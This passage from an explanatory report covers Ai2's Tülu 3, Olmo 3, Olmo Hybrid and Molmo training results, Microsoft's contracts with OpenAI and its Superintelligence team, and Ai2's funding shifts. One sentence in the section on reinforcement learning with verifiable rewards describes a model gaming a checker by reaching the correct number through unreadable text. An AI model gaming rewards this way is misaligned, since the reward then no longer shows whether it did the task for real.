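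| Chance of answering 55 | Average reward | KL | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (starting model) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.31 |

For the middle row, KL = 0.71 log(0.71/0.25) + 0.29 log(0.29/0.75) = 0.47. With a penalty this heavy, the best model is right only about 71% of the time. If β is 0.1, a model that is always right scores 0.86, and the best model is right almost every time.

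The program checks only the final number, so a model could reach 55 through unreadable text, or lose its other abilities while training on arithmetic, and still receive the full reward. The penalty discourages this by keeping the model close to one that was already a reasonable assistant.

The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model after each stage, in November 2024. IFEval tests precise instructions, and the average covers 12 tests, including these.

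| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

DPO accounted for most of the improvement. RLVR improved the skills it targeted but raised the average only slightly, and not at all at 70 billion parameters.

At 70 billion parameters, Tülu 3 beat the other open-weight models of its size, averaging 76.2 against 74.1 for Meta's own assistant version of Llama and 72.8 for Qwen 2.5. At 8 billion, it averaged 65.1 and trailed a slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 model, which averaged 66.5. Lambert and colleagues, who reported these figures, still describe Tülu 3 as better than every other open-weight model of its size.

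### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Olmo 3 kept the three stages but aimed them at reasoning. The main version, Olmo 3 Think, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The team fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples. Models from other companies, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, wrote most of the reasoning in those examples.

By the end of that stage, the model no longer improved by imitating a stronger model's answers. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version further on answers from Qwen 3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They then used the same answers in direct preference optimization (DPO), pairing each with a worse one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about one fiftieth of the size. The average rose to 72.9, which showed that the model could still learn from the difference between good and bad answers.

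Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage used about 100,000 prompts in maths, code, instruction following and general chat. A program ran the model's code against test cases. Chat responses have no answer that a program can check, so another language model scored them, which is a looser sense of "verifiable" than passing a test.

The team also changed the algorithm. Olmo 3's training compares several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the model answers the pencil problem eight times and is right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the software discards the group and picks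 another prompt.

Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, which limits how much a model can change. Other developers had already dropped it for that reason, and the team found that training stayed stable without it. Mixing the four kinds of prompt may have partly replaced the penalty. A model trained only on precise instructions got better at following them but worse at chat, while one trained on mixed prompts did well at both.

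Most of the computing went into generating answers. For the larger model, 160 chips generated answers and 64 did the training, and the training chips were still idle three quarters of the time. Answers averaged 14,628 tokens, but some ran to the limit of 32,000. Waiting for the longest answer in each batch would have wasted up to 54% of the machines' capacity, so the software started a new answer as soon as an old one finished. It also sent updated parameters to the machines while they were still generating answers. These and smaller changes more than tripled the speed, from 881 to 2,949 tokens a second in a test on two machines.

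On 12 December 2025, Ai2 released an improved version, Olmo 3.1. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the team made it by continuing the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. The scores were still rising, but the team stopped because it ran short of computing power.

The table gives Ai2's own measurements from late 2025 for the 32-billion-parameter models. AIME is an American maths competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, IFBench tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

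| Test | Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | After DPO | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |

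Olmo 3.1 was the best fully open reasoning model of its size. It was better than Qwen 3 at competition maths but worse in code, logic and knowledge. Its large lead on IFBench calls for some caution, because its training prompts included constraints from that benchmark's training set.

Olmo 3's public training data made it much easier to interpret a check for leaked test questions. Other researchers had found that some models improve at maths even when the rewards are random, possibly because they had seen the test questions in earlier training and any further training brings the answers back. The team trained the smaller Olmo 3 with random rewards, and it did not improve on any of the tests, which is good evidence that the questions had not leaked into its data.

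### Olmo Hybrid

Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 released in March 2026, has 7 billion parameters and is much like the smaller Olmo 3 model, except that recurrent layers replace the sliding-window layers. A recurrent layer has a memory of fixed size that it updates with every token, instead of storing vectors for each earlier token. It therefore needs no more memory for a long text than for a short one.

The layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Each token supplies a key, which works like a label, and a value to store under it. If the memory holds the value s under that key and the new value is v, the layer stores

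αs + β(v − αs)

The layer computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, for each token. α controls how much the old memory fades, and β controls how much of the error the layer corrects. If s = 4, v = 10, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the old value fades to 3.6, which leaves an error of 6.4, and the updated value is 3.6 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 6.8. With β = 1, v would replace the old value completely.

A fixed-size memory eventually overflows, and the layer then loses details that attention could still look up, so Olmo Hybrid keeps full attention in every fourth layer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tests different proportions of attention layers in small models. The results for models with a billion parameters are below, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The measure is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. For example, a probability of 1/16 for a four-letter answer is 4 bits over 4 bytes,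 or 1 bit per byte.

| Share of attention layers | Maths | Code | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary model) | 0.622 | 0.492 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.610 | 0.484 | 0.928 |
| 25% (as in Olmo Hybrid) | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.914 |
| 12.5% | 0.612 | 0.486 | 0.927 |
| 0% | 0.624 | 0.485 | 0.921 |

The mix with 25% attention was best for maths and questions, but the differences are small. The choice of recurrent layer also matters. With Mamba2, an older type, the same mix was worse than the ordinary model in all three columns.

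Ai2 claimed that the hybrid design roughly doubles data efficiency. Its evidence is that the full-size Olmo Hybrid reached the same MMLU score as the smaller Olmo 3 after about half as many tokens. This is compatible with the modest differences in the table, because scores improve slowly as data grows. For example, if doubling the data lowers bits per byte by 3%, then a design with 3% lower bits per byte on the same data matches the other design trained on twice as much.

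Still, the factor of two comes from one benchmark and one pair of large models, and it could differ for code or maths. It also measures tokens, not computing time. A developer running out of good text gains the full benefit, but one short of chips gains it only if the hybrid processes each token as quickly as the other model.

### Molmo

Ai2 released Molmo in September 2024. In Molmo, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a language model reads them along with the text. Molmo came in four versions, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

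The difficulty was getting detailed descriptions of pictures without having a closed commercial model write them. People who type descriptions tend to write only a sentence. *Molmo and PixMo* instead had each person describe a picture aloud for 60 to 90 seconds, and software turned the speech into text. A language model that could not see the picture then tidied up the wording. Speaking is faster than typing, and requiring a recording makes it harder to paste in text from a chatbot.

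These descriptions are the core of PixMo, Molmo's training data. PixMo also has questions and answers about pictures, and a large set of examples in which people pointed at things. Molmo learned from the pointing examples to give locations in its answers. It writes a point as two percentages, the distance from the left edge and the distance from the top. In a picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high, the point (25, 50) is 200 pixels from the left and 300 from the top.

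Pointing makes counting more reliable because the model can mark each object before it gives the total. It also lets a user see which objects the model missed. Pointing could also help a program find the right button on a screen or a robot find an object to pick up. Points are quicker to collect than the boxes Krishna's team had gathered for Visual Genome, but they do not show an object's size.

The largest Molmo did better than other open models of the time, including Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2-VL 72B, and about as well as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models. The survey summarises results from 11 academic benchmarks and 325,231 comparisons in which people chose between two models' answers. This was a strong result for a nonprofit in 2024, although all of these models are now old.

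The largest version of Molmo started from Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and used CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, so the survey's description of Molmo as built entirely from scratch is not quite right. Neither company had published its model's training data. Ai2 had avoided copying a closed model's descriptions of pictures, but it still depended on other companies' pretraining.

Molmo 2 followed in December 2025 and added support for video and multiple images. It can point to where and when something happens in a video and track an object from frame to frame.

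### How efficient was the training?

Ai2 often said that it got good results from small budgets, which is one reason a company with plenty of chips might want its researchers. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the larger Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, based on 1,024 chips running for 56 days at $2 per chip per hour. They also say it came close to Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. That ratio is correct, since Qwen 3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Because the two models are the same size, Olmo 3 also used roughly a sixth of the computing.

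Comparing base models, before post-training, is more informative. The table uses test scores from Ai2's Olmo 3 report and each developer's published token counts. The computing figures are estimates based on six operations per parameter per token.

| Base model | Tokens (trillions) | Operations (10²⁴) | Maths | Code | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.8 | 1.1 | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
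| Marin 32B | 6.5 | 1.2 | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 | 2.3 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18 | 3.5 | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 6.3 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 80.1 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 | 6.3 | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| K2-V2 70B | 15 | 6.3 | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 |

Olmo 3 matched Llama 3.1 70B in maths and beat it in code with less than a fifth of the training computation. Marin is the closest comparison because it is the same size and was trained on a similar number of tokens. Olmo 3 scored 12.6 points higher than Marin in maths and 8.9 points higher in code, but slightly lower on science questions. Its advantage was in the subjects that mid-training targeted. Models trained with two or three times as much computation as Olmo 3 scored higher on science questions.

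The comparison may understate Olmo 3's gap to Qwen 2.5, because the team used most of these tests while developing the model. The gap was wider on the four tests they kept aside until the end. In maths, for instance, Olmo 3 was 2.8 points behind on the tests used in development and 11.1 points behind on the new one, where it scored 29.6 to Qwen 2.5's 40.7.

Ai2 also trained Olmo 3 on data generated by other companies' models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ and DeepSeek R1. Those models were expensive to train, and Ai2's budget doesn't include that expense. The $2.75 million also excludes salaries, the smaller model and the experiments that led to the recipe.

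The models in the table are also all dense. DeepSeek V3, a mixture of experts from December 2024, has about as many active parameters as Olmo 3 but 671 billion in total. Its estimated cost, again counting only the chips, was $5.6 million, twice that of Olmo 3 for a far larger model. Olmo 3 was cheap for a dense model of its quality, and the comparison with Marin suggests that the team was good at choosing data. But this doesn't show that the same people would do equally well with a mixture of experts and a budget a hundred times larger, which Ai2 never had.

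### Who did what

The Olmo 3 report lists the roles of its 67 authors. The five under technical leadership are Hajishirzi, Kyle Lo, Luca Soldaini, Nathan Lambert and Pradeep Dasigi. Hajishirzi is also listed under mentorship and strategy, as are Farhadi and Noah Smith. Lo and Soldaini worked on the training data and the base model, and Lambert and Dasigi worked on post-training. Lambert was also the first author of the Tülu 3 report, and Hajishirzi was the last.

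Olmo 3 does not list Krishna or Lebrecht as authors. Krishna's main project was Molmo, which lists Matt Deitke and Christopher Clark as first authors and Aniruddha Kembhavi as last author. It also lists Ross Girshick, who had worked with Farhadi on YOLO.

Farhadi mostly directed and advised the work on these models, while Hajishirzi and Krishna ran the research. The engineers and researchers who worked for them had much of the detailed knowledge, such as how to filter web data or keep a reinforcement learning run stable. Microsoft also had a small part in the work before it hired anyone. In their acknowledgements, Ettinger and colleagues thank its cloud division, Azure, for contributing to Olmo 3.

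## 2019 to March 2026: Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI and its decision to train its own models

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which was then a research lab with no major product. For the next six years Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its most capable language models, and their contract limited which models Microsoft could train on its own. The companies lifted most of those limits on 28 October 2025. Nine days later, Microsoft announced the Superintelligence team.

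### The investments

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI partly out of fear of Google. In June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had compared Google's and Microsoft's ability to train models and become "very, very worried". GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents about the partnership, reports that Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself. Nadella and Scott chose OpenAI because they thought its research on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

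OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft also gained the power to block a merger or reorganisation of OpenAI, because major decisions needed the approval of investors who had put in most of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85% of it.

Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence in 2020 to GPT-3, the model that Hajishirzi's group later used for Self-Instruct. It invested up to $2 billion more in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. With the 2023 investment, Microsoft (2023) promised to use OpenAI's models throughout its consumer and business products. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, already ran on them. Other companies could use the models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

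Azure also ran all of OpenAI's own computing, so some of the money came back to Microsoft as cloud fees. Nadella testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, that Microsoft also received income from a share of OpenAI's profits and the return on its equity (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Quartz reported from the same trial that a Microsoft executive put the total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion.

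Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power away from its own AI researchers. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he said, according to GeekWire. Stressing how much Microsoft had risked helped its defence, but Nadella had worried about relying on OpenAI long before the lawsuit. In April 2022 he wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built its personal computer around Microsoft's operating system in the early 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

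The licence and the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI gave Microsoft some protection. But Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, which fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 without consulting Microsoft. Nadella offered to hire Altman and his staff, which Microsoft estimated would cost about $25 billion. Hundreds of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave that weekend. The board reinstated Altman within five days, so Microsoft kept its supplier.

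Four months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and other researchers from Inflection AI. Fortune (2024) put the price of Inflection's intellectual property at $650 million. By May 2024, Fortune was covering reports that Suleyman's division was working on a large language model called MAI-1.

### What the contract did not allow

Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI gave it no rights to technology developed after AGI, so it would lose access to future models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. A later agreement defined AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit, according to a history of the clause by the software developer Simon Willison. The systems did not need to have earned that profit yet, but The Decoder notes that Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether they could.

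The Wall Street Journal reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI by itself until 2030. Suleyman confirmed the ban, but not the date, in a December 2025 interview that VentureBeat quotes.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the agreement capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Such a cap is easier to check than a ban on AGI, which has no agreed definition. Goldman and Kahn describe the cap in calculations per second, but a cap on model size makes sense only as a total number of calculations, since a slower cluster can do the same training over a longer time.

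Neither company has published the figure. Suppose it was 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters could train on

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 16.7 trillion tokens

A model with 400 billion active parameters could train on only 4.2 trillion tokens. Under a cap like this on training operations, a developer can make a model larger only by training it on less data. Buying more chips makes the run finish sooner but does not allow a better model. Better data and training methods, which were the Olmo team's strengths, still help because they get more out of each operation.

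Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation." While the limitation applied, Microsoft worked on smaller language models and on image and speech models.

### The October 2025 agreement

In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent under the 2019 agreement to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. OpenAI also wanted to pay Microsoft less than the existing 20% of its revenue. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its rights beyond 2030.

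The companies signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September and the final one on 28 October. The table compares the main terms of the new deal with the earlier ones. Its sources are the companies' joint statement on the new deal (Microsoft, 2025), the terms Microsoft set out that January (Microsoft, 2025), and GeekWire's account of the court documents.

| Subject | Before | From 28 October 2025 |
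|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2030, excluding models made after AGI | Until 2032, including models made after AGI |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an independent panel of experts agrees |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred | Allowed, alone or with other companies |
| Microsoft's stake in the for-profit arm | 32.5%, not counting recent funding rounds | About 27%, valued at about $135 billion |
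| OpenAI's cloud computing | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal, but OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Azure services |

Microsoft's percentage fell because new investors had put money into OpenAI, not because Microsoft sold shares. The stake was worth almost ten times the $13.8 billion that GeekWire says Microsoft had invested. The new agreement also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns.

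The deal let OpenAI restructure, develop some products jointly with other companies, release open-weight models that met certain criteria, and sell US national security agencies access to its models on any cloud. Microsoft also gave up any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud competitor.

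The revenue share would stay in place until the panel verified AGI, although OpenAI could spread its payments over a longer period. In early 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said the October terms had not changed. They amended the agreement again in April.

Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, ends in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Its rights to model weights, architecture and fine-tuning code, which do not count as research, last until 2032. If OpenAI produces a new model in 2031, Microsoft can run and fine-tune it but has no right to learn the methods behind it. The licence therefore gives Microsoft time to learn to train frontier models, but the company still needs people who already know how to train them.

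Microsoft remained subject to one computing limit. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before the panel has verified that OpenAI has reached it, the resulting models must stay below a computing threshold. The companies described the threshold as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so it probably mattered little in 2025. The limit doesn't apply to models that Microsoft builds without OpenAI's technology, which is one reason for the company to build models from scratch.

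### The Superintelligence team and its aims

When Suleyman launched the team on 6 November 2025, he told Goldman and Kahn that his division had already been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year. He said Microsoft was now better off because it could pursue superintelligence alone and still work closely with OpenAI.

In his announcement, Suleyman argued for "humanist superintelligence" on grounds of safety. He expects a superintelligent system to keep learning and improving. Every company and government with such a system would therefore have to keep it contained (secure and under control) and aligned (caring enough about humans not to harm them) after every improvement. Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how this could work. He therefore prefers limited systems for particular fields, which he thinks would be easier to contain.

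Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for medical diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors in Microsoft's study had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so the gap in a hospital would be smaller. MAI-DxO coordinates other companies' language models rather than being a model itself, and it got its best result with OpenAI's o3. The example supports Suleyman's view that a system for one field can be very useful, but it also shows that such a system can depend heavily on a general model.

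Microsoft's plans also went beyond systems for single fields. In the same week, Suleyman told Axios that future gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and that Microsoft was pursuing it. "We are accelerationists," he said, though he wanted some constraints. He did not specify which abilities Microsoft would refuse to build or how much autonomy would be too much. He acknowledged that developers who took fewer precautions might move faster. Goldman and Kahn called superintelligence "better marketing than science" for now, a criticism they applied to the whole industry.

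Besides Simonyan, the team started with several researchers Microsoft had already hired from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Goldman and Kahn. Suleyman told Axios he was looking for more people with a background in fundamental research. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna have that background.

His timetable was vague. He told Axios that the first frontier models would take a year or two, and he told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would take several years to be fully on the path to leading the field. By April 2026 he was aiming to reach the state of the art "certainly by 2027", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). That is consistent with the longer end of the estimate he gave Axios.

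### Why not keep using OpenAI's models?

Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models for another seven years, and training its own would be expensive. But in February 2026 Suleyman told the Financial Times that Microsoft needed its own frontier models and "gigawatt-scale compute", according to OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*. A gigawatt can power roughly half a million AI chips, if each needs two kilowatts including cooling. Ai2 had trained its larger Olmo 3 model on about a thousand chips.

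Microsoft decided to train its own models partly to lower its running costs. It runs a model every time someone uses Copilot, so a cheaper model that works equally well saves money on every request. In their March 2026 messages to staff, Nadella and Suleyman both listed lower running costs among the goals for the in-house models.

Nadella gave other reasons in June 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. Microsoft designs its own AI chips, and he saw no point in doing so without also building a model, because the two work best when designed together. He also wanted models that business customers could train further on their own data, and agreed with the interviewer that such deep customisation was possible only with Microsoft's own models. When the interviewer remarked that time was running out on Microsoft's access to OpenAI's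 technology, Nadella replied that five years were left.

By then Microsoft was willing to give up some short-term income to train its own models. In January 2026 its Azure results fell about 0.1% short of expectations after it kept more computing power for its own research and products. Nadella said Microsoft was also turning down some AI start-ups that wanted to rent chips. In 2022 he had given OpenAI priority over Microsoft's own teams, but those teams were now getting more of the chips.

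### The models released before April 2026

On 28 August 2025, while the old contract still applied, Microsoft AI introduced two models of its own. MAI-Voice-1 turned text into speech and could produce a minute of audio in under a second on one chip. MAI-1-preview was a general mixture-of-experts language model. Microsoft said it had trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, nearly 15 times as many as Ai2 used for Olmo 3. Microsoft did not say how long the training took, so the total computation cannot be worked out from the number of chips.

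Suleyman said in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) that a company of Microsoft's size needed the expertise to create the strongest models in the world. Microsoft claimed that its two new models matched the best available, but this overstated MAI-1-preview's performance. The model started in 13th place for text on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

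Microsoft did better with images. MAI-Image-1 entered the top ten of the same site's ranking in October 2025, and its successor, MAI-Image-2, came third in March 2026, behind models from Google and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet*. But an image model cannot write code or carry out office tasks. Neowin's *Microsoft aims to reduce dependency on OpenAI* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's models still powered core Microsoft features. Microsoft had no general language model to succeed MAI-1-preview until June 2026.

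### The reorganisation of March 2026

After the Copilot merger of 17 March 2026, Copilot's new head, Andreou, reported directly to Nadella and secondarily to Suleyman, his former boss. Suleyman kept the Superintelligence team and joined a five-person group that coordinates Copilot. He told staff he would still help with product strategy and attend many of the same meetings.

Nadella and Suleyman presented the change as a bigger commitment to training models. Nadella wrote that progress on models was "more critical than ever" and promised the team people and computing power. Suleyman wrote that he had come to Microsoft with an "overriding mission" to create superintelligence and could now give it all his energy. In an interview with The Verge that June, quoted by Gizmodo, he said the shift had been "a long time in the planning" and that the October contract had made it possible. AInauten's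 *Microsoft’s new ‘superintelligence’ game plan is all about business* puts the preparation at up to nine months, which would mean it began around June 2025, before Microsoft was free to pursue AGI.

Others thought the reorganisation gave Suleyman a smaller job. SAMexpert's *Microsoft's Copilot Reorganisation* described him as stepping back from running products. It counted the change as the fifth restructuring in two and a half years and reported that only 3.3% of potential business users had paid for Copilot. *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (Law, 2026) put a similar figure "at the heart" of the change.

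Suleyman's account of why he joined Microsoft leaves out a large part of his original job. Nadella's (2024) memo announcing Suleyman's arrival, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, emphasised consumer products that people would love. Two years later Suleyman no longer ran those products, so his role had narrowed. But the low sales figures are weak evidence that Nadella was punishing him, because they are for the business version of Copilot, which Suleyman had not run. Microsoft was also recruiting for his remaining team and giving it more computing power. If training models mattered more to Microsoft than running Copilot, as Nadella said it did, then Suleyman's new role was a promotion, but his position now depended on models that his team had yet to build.

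## August 2025 to June 2026: Ai2's funding changes and its researchers leave for Microsoft

Paul Allen's fortune has paid for most of Ai2's work since 2014, through three organisations in turn. His holding company, Vulcan Inc., funded the institute first, his estate took over after he died in October 2018, and a foundation, FFST, is now the main funder. His sister, Jody Allen, leads the estate, chairs FFST's board and sits on Ai2's board.

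### From the Allen estate to FFST

In 2022 the estate supplied more than 95% of Ai2's $100 million budget. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive, told GeekWire that the estate had committed to supporting Ai2 in perpetuity. The two sides were still working out a ten-year plan with exact amounts for 2023 to 2033. Etzioni expected both the estate's contribution to rise above $100 million a year and Ai2's own fundraising to grow.

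The budget did grow, as the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* show:

| Year | Contributions received | Share of revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $103.0 million | 99.8% | $97.3 million |
| 2023 | $110.5 million | 99.6% | $110.9 million |
| 2024 | $203.7 million | 99.0% | $145.4 million |

Ai2 earned almost nothing by itself, so it depended heavily on what its donors wanted. Its royalties in 2022 came to $119,066, less than half a day's expenses. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $81.5 million, enough for about seven months at that year's rate of spending.

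The estate's role then passed to the Fund for Science and Technology (FFST). The foundation was created in 2022 and spent three years choosing its first grantees before its public launch in August 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review. It supports bioscience, the environment and AI "for the public good", in its own words. Its first chief executive was Lynda Stuart, a physician-scientist who had led the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design.

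FFST committed to spending at least $500 million over its first four years, an average of $125 million a year across all three fields. Ai2 alone spent more than that in 2024. If the $500 million includes Ai2's funding, fully funding Ai2 at its 2024 level of spending would leave nothing for bioscience and the environment unless FFST spent more than its minimum.

If FFST pays for fewer large models, the reason is more likely to be its priorities than a shortage of money. Paul Allen directed that the proceeds from selling his sports teams go to philanthropy, and GeekWire expects FFST to oversee a large part of them. The sale of the Portland Trail Blazers reportedly valued the team at $4.25 billion, and the Seattle Seahawks may sell for more than $9 billion.

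### The reported switch to proposals

Until 2026 Ai2 received an overall sum each year. In March, people familiar with the situation told GeekWire that FFST was moving to funding Ai2 through proposals. They expected FFST to favour real-world applications of AI over open foundation models, the large general models that other developers build on. Ai2 already had the money for all its 2026 programmes, so the change would affect later work.

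A general budget lets the institute's managers spend several months and a few million dollars on a model like Olmo that has no particular use. When the money comes through proposals, the funder decides project by project whether to pay for such work. To a funder interested in applications, a tool for tracking illegal fishing or sorting cancer records is easier to justify than a better mix of web text for pretraining, although the tool may eventually depend on that mix.

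FFST's spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the foundation was still developing its broader programme strategies. This did not deny the reported change, because a foundation can change how it pays an institute without changing the institute's mission. The spokesperson also did not specify which projects FFST would support from 2027. The reported change may still be consistent with the promise of support in perpetuity that Etzioni described in 2022, since that support can come as project grants.

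The only public evidence linking FFST's plans to the departures comes from GeekWire's unnamed sources. In May, GeekWire stated as fact that the new process had contributed to the researchers leaving, but gave no new evidence. The sources' account is plausible because it fits FFST's stated interests and the foundation did not dispute it.

Stuart left FFST on 8 May 2026, nine months after its launch. A spokesperson for the estate said the decision was hers, and nobody gave a reason. Two other executives, Liz Carey and Marc Malandro, took charge until the board found a successor. A new chief executive might have different views on AI, so the preference for applied work may not last.

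Farhadi had been interested in applications too. In early 2025 he told GeekWire that Ai2 was trying to learn "what it means to fill in the gap from a model to a solution". His main example was the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of cancer centres and technology companies for which Ai2 was the AI partner. But he also wanted to keep improving every stage of model development, from data to post-training. If he and FFST disagreed, it was probably about whether applied work should add to the work of building general models or replace some of it.

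### OMAI

Ai2 had also found a large source of funding outside the Allen organisations. On 14 August 2025, the same month as FFST's launch, NSF and Nvidia announced OMAI, a project to build fully open models trained on scientific data and literature. Its first planned applications were finding new materials, predicting what proteins do and correcting known weaknesses of language models.

NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. NSF's share came from a programme for infrastructure too large for an ordinary research grant but smaller than a national facility such as a telescope. In its announcement, NSF said the cost of creating powerful AI models had outgrown the budgets of university laboratories and federally funded researchers.

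The award is a cooperative agreement, which usually gives the agency a larger part in the work than a grant does. It runs from 15 August 2025 to 31 July 2030, and NSF does not pay the full amount at the start. NSF's award record, *Research Infrastructure*, lists $18.1 million as formally committed, about a quarter of NSF's estimated $75 million share. HigherGov, a database of US government awards, listed the same committed amount in November 2025.

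Nvidia's $77 million contribution includes its HGX B300 computer systems and AI Enterprise software, according to Wells in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes the whole contribution as "technology, resources, and expertise". It is unclear whether any of it is cash. Since Nvidia makes the systems, the donation may cost the company less than $77 million.

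The difference was smaller for Ai2 because it planned to spend most of the OMAI money on computing anyway, as it told GeekWire. But Ai2 could not pay salaries with equipment, and wages and executive pay made up 57% of its expenses in 2022, according to ProPublica. A researcher with plenty of OMAI chips might therefore still need FFST's money to employ a team.

Two other companies had supporting roles. Cirrascale, a cloud provider, manages the hardware, and Supermicro supplies the machines. The scientific leaders named by Ai2 (2025) were:

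| Investigator | Institution | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Noah Smith | Ai2 and University of Washington | Principal investigator |
| Hanna Hajishirzi | University of Washington | Co-principal investigator |
| Travis Mandel | University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo | Co-principal investigator |
| Samuel Carton | University of New Hampshire | Co-principal investigator |
| Sarah Dreier | University of New Mexico | Co-principal investigator |

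Hajishirzi also worked at Ai2, but she represented the university in OMAI, so leaving Ai2 did not automatically end her part in the project. In April 2026, after she had moved to Microsoft, Ai2's *NSF Mid-Scale RI-2* still listed her as a co-principal investigator.

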